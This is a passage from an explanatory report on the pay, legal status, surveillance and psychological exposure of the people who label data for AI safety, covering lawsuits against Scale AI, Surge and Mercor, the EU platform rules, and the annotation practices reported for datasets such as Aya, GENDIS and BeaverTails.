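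Annotators told AlgorithmWatch that, counting all their unpaid time, they earned an estimated $4 or so an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. All three figures are below the national minimum wage. Each is one annotator's recollection rather than a record of logged hours, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with Scale's assurance to SOMO that safeguards keep earnings at or above the local minimum. AlgorithmWatch also found British advertisements in which Outlier offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 and warned of even lower rates for onboarding and overtime.

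### Which tasks are safety or preference labels

Only some of the work on Outlier consists of safety or preference labels:

| Task | What the annotator produces |
|---|---|
| Comparing two models' answers to the same prompt | Preference label |
| Ranking a model's answers to a medical question | Preference label |
| Flagging an answer as violent or otherwise inappropriate | Safety label |
| Finding factual or grammatical errors | Neither |
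| Designing a heart case for a model to solve | Neither |
| Writing a prompt about violence or abuse | Neither, but the model's answer may later get a safety label |
| Searching Instagram accounts or transcribing pornographic soundtracks | Neither |

The tasks in the last row come from Down's (2026) Guardian investigation, *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. She reports that Scale paid tens of thousands of people for such work. The company had recruited experts in medicine, physics and economics, supposedly to refine advanced AI systems, and some of them felt morally uncomfortable collecting strangers' personal data. An exposure limit that covered only safety labelling would not protect an annotator who transcribes pornography.

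Other tasks are harder to classify. Contract workers hired through Outlier and another platform, Alignerr, reviewed conversations between the public and Meta's chatbots. They told Business Insider that users often gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Such a review may produce a safety label, a preference label or neither, depending on what the annotator has to decide about the chatbot's answer.

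The wage claims cover everyone who did work for the company, regardless of the task, which limits what the lawsuits can show about safety and preference labels.

### Employee or contractor under California law

California presumes that a worker is an employee. Under the "ABC test" in section 2775 of its Labor Code, a company that wants to treat someone as an independent contractor has to prove three things:

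- A. The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice.
- B. The work lies outside the company's usual business.
- C. The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

The worker is an employee if the company fails any one of the test's three parts. Scale would easily pass all three for a plumber who repairs a leak at its office. Outlier annotators can choose when to log in, which helps Scale on part A, but the timers, screen monitoring and fixed rates count against the company. Part B looks even harder for Scale to pass, because labelled data is what it sells. On part C, a cardiologist who works as an annotator may have a private practice, but treating patients is not the same kind of work as ranking a chatbot's answers.

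King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, makes the first two of these points in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The firm has a commercial interest in finding misclassification, but the text of the test supports its reading of part B, which does not depend on whether workers have flexible hours.

Scale defends its use of contractors by pointing to flexibility. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* describes platforms on which people "work when and where they want". The company told Gazetteer SF, for *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*, that feedback from annotators was "overwhelmingly positive" and that its teams work to ensure fair pay. It also points out that annotators know the rate before they accept a task. Some annotators value the arrangement. AlgorithmWatch found that it particularly attracts single mothers and women who care for elderly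 relatives. Mira Wallis, a researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, quoted a woman who listed all the drawbacks of platform work but added that in the end she knew she was free.

Annotators are free to refuse tasks but can't get them when they need money. "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available," Le Bonniec told Reuters. A communications specialist who called herself Victoria told the Turkish news site Bianet that her project had tripled its workforce and cut the time allowed per task. She went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, and spent much of the rest of her time refreshing her screen. Bianet does not name her platform.

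The ABC test allows companies to let employees choose their hours, but treating annotators as employees would make it more expensive to recruit too many of them. A platform that pays only for tasks loses little by signing up three people for every job, whereas an employer that had to pay for training and required waiting would have reason to recruit fewer. The annotators it kept would have steadier work, and others would lose a source of occasional income. That loss is a better argument for contracting than flexibility alone, but its strength depends on how many annotators would rather have a small chance of work than none, and neither Scale nor its critics have published a figure.

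### Wage claims against Scale AI

Steve McKinney, an Outlier annotator from Newbury Park, California, sued Scale in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. He alleged that Outlier had promised him $25 an hour but paid only a fraction of that. His complaint describes software that took periodic screenshots, pay cuts when tasks ran past Scale's estimates, and transfers to lower-paid projects without notice. Annotators who questioned their pay on the messaging app Slack abruptly lost access to the app, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers*. McKinney also sued HireArt, a staffing firm, and several executives, including Scale's chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang.

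The defendants denied breaking the law and maintained that the annotators were independent contractors. After mediation by a retired judge, they agreed to pay $12.5 million. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem or HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The court gave preliminary approval and held a final approval hearing on 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November, according to Infobae.

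Lawyers' fees may take up to about $4.2 million, which leaves at most $8.3 million for the annotators before other costs. If 10,000 people shared that sum, they would receive an average of $830. Annotators in India, Portugal or Texas would receive nothing. The settlement does not resolve whether an Outlier annotator is an employee, and no court has decided the question. King & Siegel argue that a defeat could have cost Scale so much that settling made sense even if the company expected to win. Scale may also have wanted to avoid the expense of a trial over more than five years of records.

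In October 2024 a group of former workers sued Scale, Outlier and HireArt in federal court for dismissing more than 500 people without the required 60 days' notice. In January 2025 an annotator from San Diego sued over unpaid overtime and rest periods, and that case was still at the pre-trial stage in May 2025. Scale told Gazetteer SF that it would "vigorously defend" itself against inaccurate claims about work on its platforms.

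Chloe Agape, who lived in New York, joined Scale as a contractor in November 2023, became an hourly employee by March 2024 and moved to a salary that June. In a suit filed on 9 May 2025, she alleges that she did similar work in all three positions, that Scale's software did not count meetings and phone calls, and that she got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee. If she is right, reclassifying annotators as employees would give them stronger legal claims, but they would still have to enforce them.

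On the day Agape sued, the United States Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale, HireArt and the freelance platform Upwork. The department had been examining possible violations of the federal Fair Labor Standards Act since at least August 2024. Gazetteer SF reports no finding either way and notes that the Trump administration was relaxing enforcement on contract work, so the end of the investigation does not clear Scale.

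### The suit over disturbing prompts

Another group of Scale annotators sued in January 2025 over psychological harm. They allege that Scale had them write prompts about violence and abuse and look through graphic images without adequate mental health support. Some say they developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

This case is closer to safety labelling than the wage suits are. To test whether a model will help with something terrible, a developer needs people to write the requests and read the answers. Annotators who write the prompts have to imagine the scene in enough detail to make the request convincing, which is a different burden from reading existing passages, as annotators did under the Sama contract.

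King & Siegel say Scale disputes the claims, but they don't describe its defence in detail. Gazetteer SF listed the suit as pending in May 2025 and reported no ruling. Bianet describes the $12.5 million settlement as covering psychological harm from disturbing content, but Infobae and King & Siegel say it resolved claims over wages and expenses. Their version is more credible because they give the settlement's terms in more detail and King & Siegel treat the suit over disturbing prompts as separate.

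### Surge AI and Mercor

Surge AI, which owns the platform DataAnnotation, faced a similar suit in May 2025. Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II, a Californian annotator who had worked on chatbot answers, alleges that Surge deliberately misclassified him and others. He says it required unpaid training and set time limits that were almost impossible to meet, so that annotators lost pay. Surge did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. Bianet still listed the claims as pending in 2026.

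The law firm Clarkson represents both Cavalier and McKinney, which may partly explain why the complaints against Surge and Scale are similar. But Victoria and the annotators at Outlier described the same practices to journalists, so legal drafting is unlikely to be the only reason for the similarity.

Mercor recruits professionals and says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. The plaintiffs in *White v. Mercor*, a case in Texas, allege that the company misclassified lawyers, doctors and engineers among the more than 30,000 experts it says it has. According to the suit, Mercor sets the rates, controls the hours and monitors screens with a program called Insightful, and it deducted hours before paying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among its clients but are not defendants.

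Mercor asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator would hear each worker's claim separately. The request does not address the misclassification allegation, but granting it could affect whether any worker pursues the claim. A worker owed $600 can join a class action at almost no cost, but might have to spend more than $600 to bring a separate case. The court ruled on Mercor's motions for arbitration and dismissal on 12 November 2026, but the text of the ruling was still not public on 16 November.

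Another platform, used by Google, also required annotators to give up the right to sue collectively, according to an Intercept Brasil investigation cited by SOMO.

Mercor faces separate federal class actions, filed in April 2026, over a data breach. Bianet reports that the breach, at a third party, exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of annotators' computers. These suits concern privacy rather than wages, but they show that monitoring puts annotators at risk regardless of how the intermediary itself uses the recordings.

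Between February and April 2026, different platforms hired the screenwriter Ruth Fowler for seven projects and dismissed her from them. In an essay that Longreads recommends, she quotes Mercor's reply that it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Morse (2026) reports in Law360 another misclassification suit in July, on behalf of thousands of college students who trained AI models.

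### The complaints over tracking and face scans

In Europe the main challenge to Outlier concerns personal data. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints with data protection authorities, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It worked with DiPLab and two other organisations. The complaints ask regulators to fine Scale and examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor annotators on the platform, and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Some trackers belong to outside companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and receive IP addresses and contact details, according to AFP. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports that noyb also alleges the trackers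 capture activity on the device outside Outlier.

The complaints also cover Persona's identity checks. Annotators say they had to repeat face scans without explanation, and noyb argues that the scans break EU rules on biometric data. It considers them excessive for preventing fraud, partly because Persona may also collect location and credit data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, four annotators asked Outlier for copies of their data, as EU law entitles them to, and received no answer.

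Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It said that annotators know about and consent to its practices, that it uses standard tools to verify identities and pay people correctly, and that it does not sell their personal data. It added that a separate tool records time and screen activity, only on certain projects and only after an annotator switches it on.

Outlier's own documents partly support both sides. Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*, an article on a Czech news site, describes Outlier's August 2026 terms, which provide for roughly one screenshot a minute on selected projects, and sometimes video. In the terms, Outlier warns that the recordings may include private messages. Its privacy policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after an annotator last uses the service. These disclosures support Scale's statement that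 it tells annotators about the screen recording, but they don't show that the outside trackers are lawful. Volný also notes that sending data to Facebook or TikTok does not prove that either company used it for advertising.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, and an annotator who loses access to paid work by refusing a face scan has little freedom to refuse. Scale could argue instead that it needs identity checks to prevent fraud, and the black market in accounts would support that argument. It would be harder to justify a TikTok tracker that way. The regulators have not yet decided, and a fine would go to the state rather than to the annotators.

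### The EU directive and the ILO's proposed convention

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, addresses employment status and automated management. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based in California. It therefore covers an annotator in Lisbon but not one in Manila or Brighton.

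The directive requires each country to presume employment when the facts indicate direction and control under that country's law. The platform then has to prove otherwise. This is weaker than California's ABC test, which presumes employment from the start. An annotator in Lisbon would first have to show signs of control, such as the task timer, the screenshots and the rates that Outlier sets alone. Outlier could reply that its annotators choose their own hours, and courts in different countries may weigh these facts differently.

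Other provisions protect even annotators who really are self-employed. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons for suspending someone or refusing to pay. If the annotator asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. An annotator in the EU who was suspended like the one in India could therefore demand to know which rule they had broken. Outlier would also find it hard to rely on a clause that lets it close that person's account without notice for any reason.

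The directive also bans platforms from collecting personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work. That would matter if the regulators confirmed that trackers on Outlier capture activity elsewhere on the device. Its ban on biometric identification covers searching for a face in a database of many people, but a platform may still check that a face matches the account holder's document if the check meets the GDPR's other conditions. The directive sets no minimum rate of pay.

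The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has been working on platform work rules for the rest of the world. In June 2025 its annual conference chose a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and put the final text on the agenda for June 2026. Annotators in Kenya, India or the Philippines would gain rights enforceable against Outlier only if their governments ratified the convention and changed national law.

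### Google's annotators at GlobalLogic

Google has used GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, for some of its annotation. GlobalLogic employs people to improve the Gemini models and AI-generated search results. As employees, these annotators have wage protections that Outlier's contractors lack, but their jobs are not secure. SOMO cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers in the United States lost their jobs after raising concerns about low pay and conditions. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, since a client's needs can change at the same time.

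American labour law protects employees who complain together about their pay, so a dismissed GlobalLogic worker can take a case to the National Labor Relations Board. The same law excludes independent contractors. If Outlier removes annotators from Slack for discussing their pay, those annotators must show that they are employees before they can use that protection.

Employees in one workplace can also organise more easily than freelancers who have never met. Workers went on strike in January 2026 at the Dublin offices of Covalen, a contractor whose services for Meta include AI training.

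## Aya and other safety datasets that report pay and daily limits

Aya, a language model developed by the Canadian company Cohere, follows instructions in 101 languages. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cohere paid annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour, about US$22 at the time, which was its standard rate for complex work. Annotators spent no more than four hours a day on potentially harmful content and could refuse such work. They also had access to the support services Headspace and Lifeworks.

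An annotator working four hours at that rate earned US$88 before tax. The lowest-paid annotators on OpenAI's contract with Sama took home about $59 for a week of five nine-hour shifts. Differences in tax and living costs account for some of the gap.

The limit suits work like Aya's safety tests, in which human experts read the model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful output. By their judgement, a safety technique reduced harmful answers by 78% to 89%. The hourly rate doesn't cover all the labour behind the model, because its training data also drew on a year-long participatory project in which 2,997 people from 110 countries produced about 204,000 examples in 65 languages.

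### Conditions at Aegis, SEA-Guard and GENDIS

For its Aegis dataset, the chip company NVIDIA relied on consent instead of a limit on hours. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of about twelve annotators, all living in the United States, who labelled conversations between people and a language model over three months. NVIDIA asked for volunteers who were willing to see toxic content. The volunteers signed an "Adult Content Acknowledgement", which described the work and where to find help, and project leads met each of them regularly to check that they could continue. The word "volunteer" refers to how they joined, not to their pay, and the ethics statement gives neither a pay rate nor a daily limit.

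The team produced 86,736 labels, or about 7,200 per person. Over 65 working days, that is roughly 110 conversations per person a day. This falls between the 70 passages a shift that Sama claimed for the OpenAI project and the 150 to 250 that its annotators remembered. Without knowing the hours worked, we can't tell whether 110 conversations took a full day or only part of one.

The annotators on *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a set of models that detect harmful text in Southeast Asian languages, had a much smaller job. They were 32 graduate students who had grown up in the region, and they earned $18 an hour. Each checked 100 examples and could opt out if the material was too uncomfortable. Language models had already written and labelled about 870,000 examples per language, so the students checked at most 3,200 of roughly seven million. They rated 79.5% of those as good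 in both label and writing, and 8.2% as poor.

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these projects that reports different pay for different countries. Its nine annotators, three each in India, Kenya and Nigeria, labeled 9,600 YouTube comments. They marked whether a comment referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. The negative label covers sexism, transphobia and gender-based violence, so it is close to a safety label. Pay followed institutional day rates for short-term consultants, which depend on the country and the consultant's level.

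| Dataset | Annotators | Pay | Limit on hours | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | Paid annotators | CA$30 an hour (about US$22) | 4 a day on potentially harmful content | Counselling, right to refuse |
| Aegis | About 12, United States | Not stated | None stated | Signed acknowledgement, regular individual meetings |
| SEA-Guard | 32 graduate students from Southeast Asia | $18 an hour | None stated | Right to opt out |
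| GENDIS, India | 3 | About $4.40 a day | None stated | Content warning, breaks, contact with researchers |
| GENDIS, Nigeria | 3 | About $8.60 a day | None stated | Same as India |
| GENDIS, Kenya | 3 | About $10.47 to $13.92 a day | None stated | Same as India |

### Three standards of fair pay

Each GENDIS annotator read 3,200 comments in about 10 to 12 hours, or 11 to 14 seconds per comment. If a consultant's day is eight hours, the daily rates work out to $0.55 an hour in India, $1.08 in Nigeria and $1.31 to $1.74 in Kenya. At those rates, the whole job would have paid $5.50 to $6.60 in India, $10.75 to $12.90 in Nigeria and $13 to $21 in Kenya.

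Employers most often cite the local minimum wage. In his 2023 article, Perrigo judged Sama's pay against the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour, or $12.16 for eight hours. The lower GENDIS rate in Kenya is 14% below that and the upper rate is 14% above it. Nigeria's minimum wage law of July 2024 set 70,000 naira a month, or about 3,200 naira a working day. The GENDIS annotators there received 11,775 naira a day, more than three times as much. India sets minimum wages by state and skill. The GENDIS rate of 400 rupees a day is more than twice the national floor of 178 rupees set in 2019, but it is below Delhi's minimum for unskilled work, which was already above 600 rupees in 2024.

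A legal minimum is also a poor guide to fair pay for skilled work. The Kenyan annotators had degrees in fields such as engineering and law, and the Nigerian team's backgrounds included medicine. Even where the work is simple, the standard can justify different pay for the same task. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a project to train language models in social skills, paid annotators in the United States $1.50 for a task that was supposed to take ten minutes at most. That comes to $9 an hour, above the federal minimum of $7.25, but anyone who needed more than 12.4 minutes earned less than the minimum. Annotators in Britain got bonuses to bring their average above $14.50 an hour, because the British minimum wage is higher.

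A living wage is harder to apply to a job that lasts a day and a half, but the rate can be tested as if the work were steady. Over 22 working days a month, the Kenyan rates would come to between 29,920 and 39,776 shillings. Fairwork judged Sama's lowest monthly salary of 30,805 shillings to be short of independent living-wage estimates in 2025, so the lower GENDIS rate falls short too. The upper rate is 29% above Sama's salary and might be enough. Short-term work arguably needs a higher rate than a permanent job, because the pay also has to cover the days between contracts.

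GENDIS fails the standard of equal pay for equal work. The annotators followed the same guidelines and labelled the same number of comments, yet the best-paid Kenyan earned 3.2 times as much as an Indian colleague. Pay also differed within Kenya, where the upper rate was a third higher than the lower one for the same task, and living costs can't explain that difference. The usual defence of the gap between countries is that a dollar buys more in India than in Nairobi. Paying local rates also avoids giving a few annotators several times what others in their profession earn.

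The Indian labels also seem to have been worth no less than the others, since labels from Kenya and Nigeria were a poor substitute for them. Koch and colleagues trained a classifier on labels from two countries and tested it on the third. Its average score for recognising negative, positive and neutral comments was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 when it was trained on labels from the same country. Its score for detecting references to gender fell furthest when India was the country left out.

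Higher pay would not have cost much either. Assuming an eight-hour day, the nine annotators together earned roughly $90 to $120 for 28,800 individual judgements. Paying everyone the top Kenyan rate would have added less than $80. At SEA-Guard's $18 an hour, the total would have been about $1,900, a large percentage increase but a small sum for a project with funding from the Gates Foundation.

SEA-Guard's single rate of $18 an hour meets the standard of equal pay and is well above the maximum of $7.50 an hour that Outlier offered for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. But SEA-Guard reports where the students grew up and not where they lived, so readers can't compare the rate with a local minimum or living wage. The job was also short. At two minutes per example, a student would have earned $60 for 100 examples.

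### What an exposure limit rests on

Researchers report or recommend different daily limits, and none of these limits comes with a measurement of annotators' health. Aya's limit was four hours a day. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on answering hate speech with argument, recommends no more than three hours a day, along with regular breaks, meetings where annotators can raise problems, and an explanation of the research's social purpose. The survey calls these precautions "enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health", but Vidgen and colleagues (2019), whom it credits for them, only proposed them as sensible practice.

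For *Directed Social Regard*, Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) hired four agency workers to label hostility and support in social media posts. They paid the workers $15 an hour for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, and obtained ethics approval because the material posed a risk to mental health. Aya's daily limit also adds up to 20 hours over five days, but it covers only harmful content.

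Studies of content moderators give good reason to think that heavy exposure does harm. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who had worked eight to ten hours a day, according to medical reports filed in their Kenyan lawsuit in December 2024. As clinical assessments, the diagnoses carry more weight than the accounts of the four Sama annotators who told Perrigo that their work had scarred them. But the moderators were seeking compensation, and the reports had no comparison group of moderators who worked shorter days.

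In a 2024 survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, moderators who saw distressing material more often also reported more distress. This supports limiting exposure but doesn't show where the limit should be. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it also can't rule out that distressed people remember more of what they saw. Choosing between a daily limit of three hours and one of four is therefore a judgement about how cautious to be. No study cited here shows that either is safe, or that two hours would be noticeably better.

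To find out how daily hours affect annotators' symptoms, researchers would need to randomly assign annotators to, say, two, four or six hours a day of the same material, pay them all the same, and measure their symptoms before, during and some months after the work. An ethics board might well refuse to approve the longest hours. Researchers could instead follow annotators at companies with different limits, if the companies shared their records.

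Hours are also a crude measure of exposure. About a fifth of the GENDIS comments received a negative label, so an annotator in India read roughly 57 such comments an hour, most of them a sentence or two long. In Aegis, nearly half of the conversations fell into a category of harm, including 66 that sexualised minors. Reading conversations like those 66 for an hour is much worse than reading insults under a music video for an hour, but both count equally towards a limit in hours. A limit could instead cap the number of severe items per day, or require annotators to alternate them with harmless ones.

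A daily limit doesn't cap total hours either. An annotator who works four hours a day for 40 days spends 160 hours on the material, as many as each of Friedman's annotators worked in eight weeks. Someone on Sama's nine-hour shifts would reach that total in 18 days. Slower exposure is less harmful only if people recover between sessions, which is plausible but needs evidence.

A four-hour daily limit halves an annotator's pay for the day unless they have other paid tasks to fill the remaining hours. At the GENDIS rate in India, four hours would bring in $2.20. The right to refuse disturbing work is also worth most to annotators who can switch to other tasks at the same rate. On a platform that pays only for completed tasks, an annotator who refuses a task loses the money for it.

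Some researchers would avoid the problem by using fewer annotators. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared human and model labels for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They count sparing workers psychological harm as an advantage of using language models. Model labels cost about $0.001 per comment, compared with $0.083 for human labels. A classifier trained on nearly 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels outperformed classifiers trained on the much smaller human set.

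Hakimi and colleagues still had people label the 1,200 comments used to test the classifiers, because they consider human judgement essential for evaluation. Developers who follow this approach will need fewer annotators, but those who remain may see a higher share of difficult and disturbing cases. They also lose the income from easy ones. The savings depend on annotators' pay. A GENDIS annotator in India received about $0.002 per comment, only around twice the price of a label from GPT-5.2.

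### Pay, fatigue and the quality of labels

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran the best-known experiment on whether better pay produces better work. They varied what people earned for sorting images and solving word puzzles on Amazon Mechanical Turk. People who received more per task completed more tasks, but their work was no more accurate. The result doesn't support the idea that paying annotators more improves their labels, which would give developers a commercial reason to raise pay.

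Mason and Watts found that people paid for each completed puzzle did better work than people paid for each word they found. This suggests that the unit of payment can matter more than the amount. However, neither task involved disturbing content or a conflict of values, and the sums were small, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who have to judge abuse for weeks at a wage that doesn't cover the rent.

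Differences in pay between the GENDIS countries offer a comparison from actual annotation work. Koch and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Country | Pay per day | Agreement on whether gender is mentioned | Agreement on the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $4.40 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Kenya | $10.47 to $13.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
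| Nigeria | $8.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The lowest-paid team agreed most, which is evidence against any simple rule that a team's agreement rises with its pay. It doesn't show that low pay improves labels, because there were only three annotators per country and each team read different comments. Nigeria's comments were often ambiguous. Annotators could not settle whether "big boy" or "man must hustle" was a description, praise or a stereotype, and the country accounted for 306 of the 362 gender-related comments on which no two annotators chose the same evaluation. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accurate labels, since three people can make the same mistake.

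The wording of a task can greatly affect how much annotators agree. In an early pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators only whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and Fleiss' kappa was just 0.175. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement in the next pilot, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49. The two measures are similar enough for the improvement to be real, although the comments and annotators may have differed. A developer that wants more consistent labels may therefore gain more from rewriting its questions than from raising pay, in which case the main argument for a raise is fairness.

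Evidence on fatigue is thinner. Agreement in the German study fell from 0.49 in the one-hour pilot to 0.43 in the main round, which took each annotator about three hours. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could harder comments or the fall from six to three in the number of people labelling each shared item. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a study in which 31 annotators rated model-written text for bias and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item, to reduce fatigue and encourage careful reading. The researchers did not compare results with and without the minimum, so its effect on fatigue and accuracy is unknown. Outlier's task timers, by contrast, penalise slowness.

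A minimum time per item can also lower annotators' hourly earnings if they are paid per task. If an item takes ten seconds to judge, an annotator who must wait 30 seconds earns a third as much per hour. Hourly pay avoids this and removes the incentive to rush, but the employer then needs another way to notice people who do very little. Friedman and colleagues, Cohere and the SEA-Guard team all report their pay by the hour.

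### Disclosure without verification

Few large developers publish even as much as Cohere did. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, assessed whether ten developers disclosed who employed their annotators, what they earned and how they were protected. Most disclosed nothing about wages. Academic researchers have more reason to include these details because conferences often ask for them, but some give a full account and others only a sentence. BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University, reports both what its annotators earned and how long they worked each day.

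Researchers who report on pay and working conditions are usually describing their own conduct. An ethics board may approve a plan for paying annotators, as in Friedman's project, without later checking what they received. Koch and colleagues state that GENDIS had no formal ethics review. Journalists and outside assessors sometimes check, as Perrigo did when he read Sama's payslips, but they rarely examine a research project with a dozen annotators.

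Some pay statements are too unclear to check. The bias study with the 30-second minimum gives its pay as "$11/hour above the federal minimum wage". Most readers will take this to mean $11 an hour, which is above the federal minimum of $7.25, but it could also mean $18.25. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) contradicts itself. It says that four of its six annotators, two researchers and two licensed counsellors, worked without pay, and that the other two were paid per example. A few lines later, it says the annotators receive 20 yuan (about $2.80) an hour, which it calls fair because the rate is based on their own reported wages and at least matches local minimum wages.

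A reported hourly rate is also accurate only if the hours are. Hakimi and colleagues, who break down their annotation costs in unusual detail, used £9 an hour, which the recruitment platform Prolific recommends as a good rate. Six annotators shared £162 for the main round, or £27 each for three hours. Each labelled about 1,100 comments, which leaves 9.7 seconds per comment, compared with the 18 seconds allowed in the pilot. An annotator who still needed 18 seconds would have worked five and a half hours and earned £4.87 an hour. People get faster with practice, so the real rate was probably between £4.87 and £9, but logged working times would be needed to confirm it.

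In the same breakdown, Prolific's fee was £78 of the £312 total, so the annotators received 75% of the client's money. Under OpenAI's contract with Sama, the workers received about a tenth. The comparison favors Prolific because its annotators pay their own taxes and provide their own equipment, and the platform doesn't employ supervisors for each project.

Disclosing pay also exposes researchers to criticism. Koch and colleagues published their day rates because they believe documentation should make annotators' pay visible, so anyone can calculate that a label from India cost a fifth of a cent. NVIDIA gave no rate for Aegis and so avoids that kind of criticism. As long as disclosure is voluntary, researchers who pay badly have a reason to write only that compensation was fair.

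## BeaverTails and its claim of universal values

BeaverTails is a public safety dataset from Peking University. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report the annotators' pay, the test they had to pass and the guidelines they followed. They also write that the annotators strive to judge by "universal values", so readers can compare that claim with how the labels were produced.

BeaverTails contains about 334,000 safety labels on nearly 100,000 question-answer pairs. The questions come from Anthropic's collection of deliberately provocative prompts and from a Chinese safety test, and Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote the answers. Annotators first checked each pair against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked different answers to the same question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. A precise recipe for methamphetamine would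 rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

### Pay and selection

The researchers hired the annotators through an intermediary, AIJet Data, which assembled a full-time team of 70. The annotators worked eight hours a day on weekdays and earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, or $281 to $364 for a 40-hour week. This is 2.0 to 2.6 times the Beijing minimum of $3.55 an hour. The researchers agreed to pay AIJet more than the market rate so that they could insist on qualified people. They don't disclose the price, so the annotators' share of it is unknown. They also don't report limiting exposure to less than the full working day, although 55% of the labels were "unsafe".

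AIJet started with about 200 candidates. Those it hired had passed the College English Test, a Chinese national exam, and had scored at least 90% on a trial graded against the researchers' answers. Such a trial removes candidates who are careless or misread the questions, but it can also remove people who disagree with the researchers.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 80 of the trial's 100 questions are clear and 20 depend on values. Every candidate has a 95% chance of answering each clear question correctly. On each of the other 20, members of group A have a 70% chance of matching the researchers' answer, and members of group B have a 30% chance. The average score is 90 in group A and 82 in group B. About 58% of group A reach the pass mark of 90, but only 0.3% of group B do. If 100 people from each group apply, the team will probably contain nobody from group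 B, even though no one asked the candidates about their opinions.

Ji, Liu and colleagues do not describe the questions in their trial. If all of them were clear, it tested only care and comprehension.

### How agreement rose to about 90%

AIJet's checkers reviewed the annotators' labels and passed each batch to the researchers, who sampled at least 10% of it. The researchers accepted a batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. In the first two weeks they rejected every batch, and AIJet urgently asked for face-to-face meetings. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

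Annotators who had scored 90% in the trial therefore did much worse on the real material. Carelessness was one reason, but they and the researchers also disagreed about how far an answer's correctness should affect its safety label, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. At that stage annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step. The researchers then split the task and introduced the 14 categories as a series of yes-or-no questions, which raised agreement by about 15%. They write that this helped the annotators understand "our intentions".

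Agreement with the researchers measures how well annotators carry out the researchers' intentions. If the researchers had decided that any answer in favour of gun control was unsafe, a well-trained team could have reached 90% agreement just as easily. A bias shared by annotators and researchers would raise the figure. Ji, Liu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They decided against requiring 100% agreement because it was unrealistic and commercially unviable, and because it might introduce more of the research team's own biases.

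The annotators agreed with one another on 81.68% of safety labels. This is consistent with their 90% agreement with the researchers. If two annotators each match the researchers 90% of the time and their disagreements with the researchers are independent, they give the same label with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If many annotators had shared a view that the researchers rejected, they would have agreed with one another more often. But this calculation can't reveal a view that the annotators and researchers all shared.

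Agreement on the rankings was much lower, at 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Under the guidelines, annotators use their best judgement when answers are hard to tell apart, so personal views probably influence the preference labels more than the safety labels.

### Universal values and similar backgrounds

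The phrase "universal values" appears in the paper's discussion of limitations. In the same sentence, the researchers concede that the annotators' "similar cultural backgrounds" may have narrowed the range of human preferences in the data. They report the annotators' college education and good English, but not their ages, regions or political views.

The two halves of the sentence are compatible, because people can try to judge by universal values and still give the answers common where they grew up. The researchers are also vouching for people AIJet recruited and managed. The paper does not examine whether annotators could judge their own neutrality accurately.

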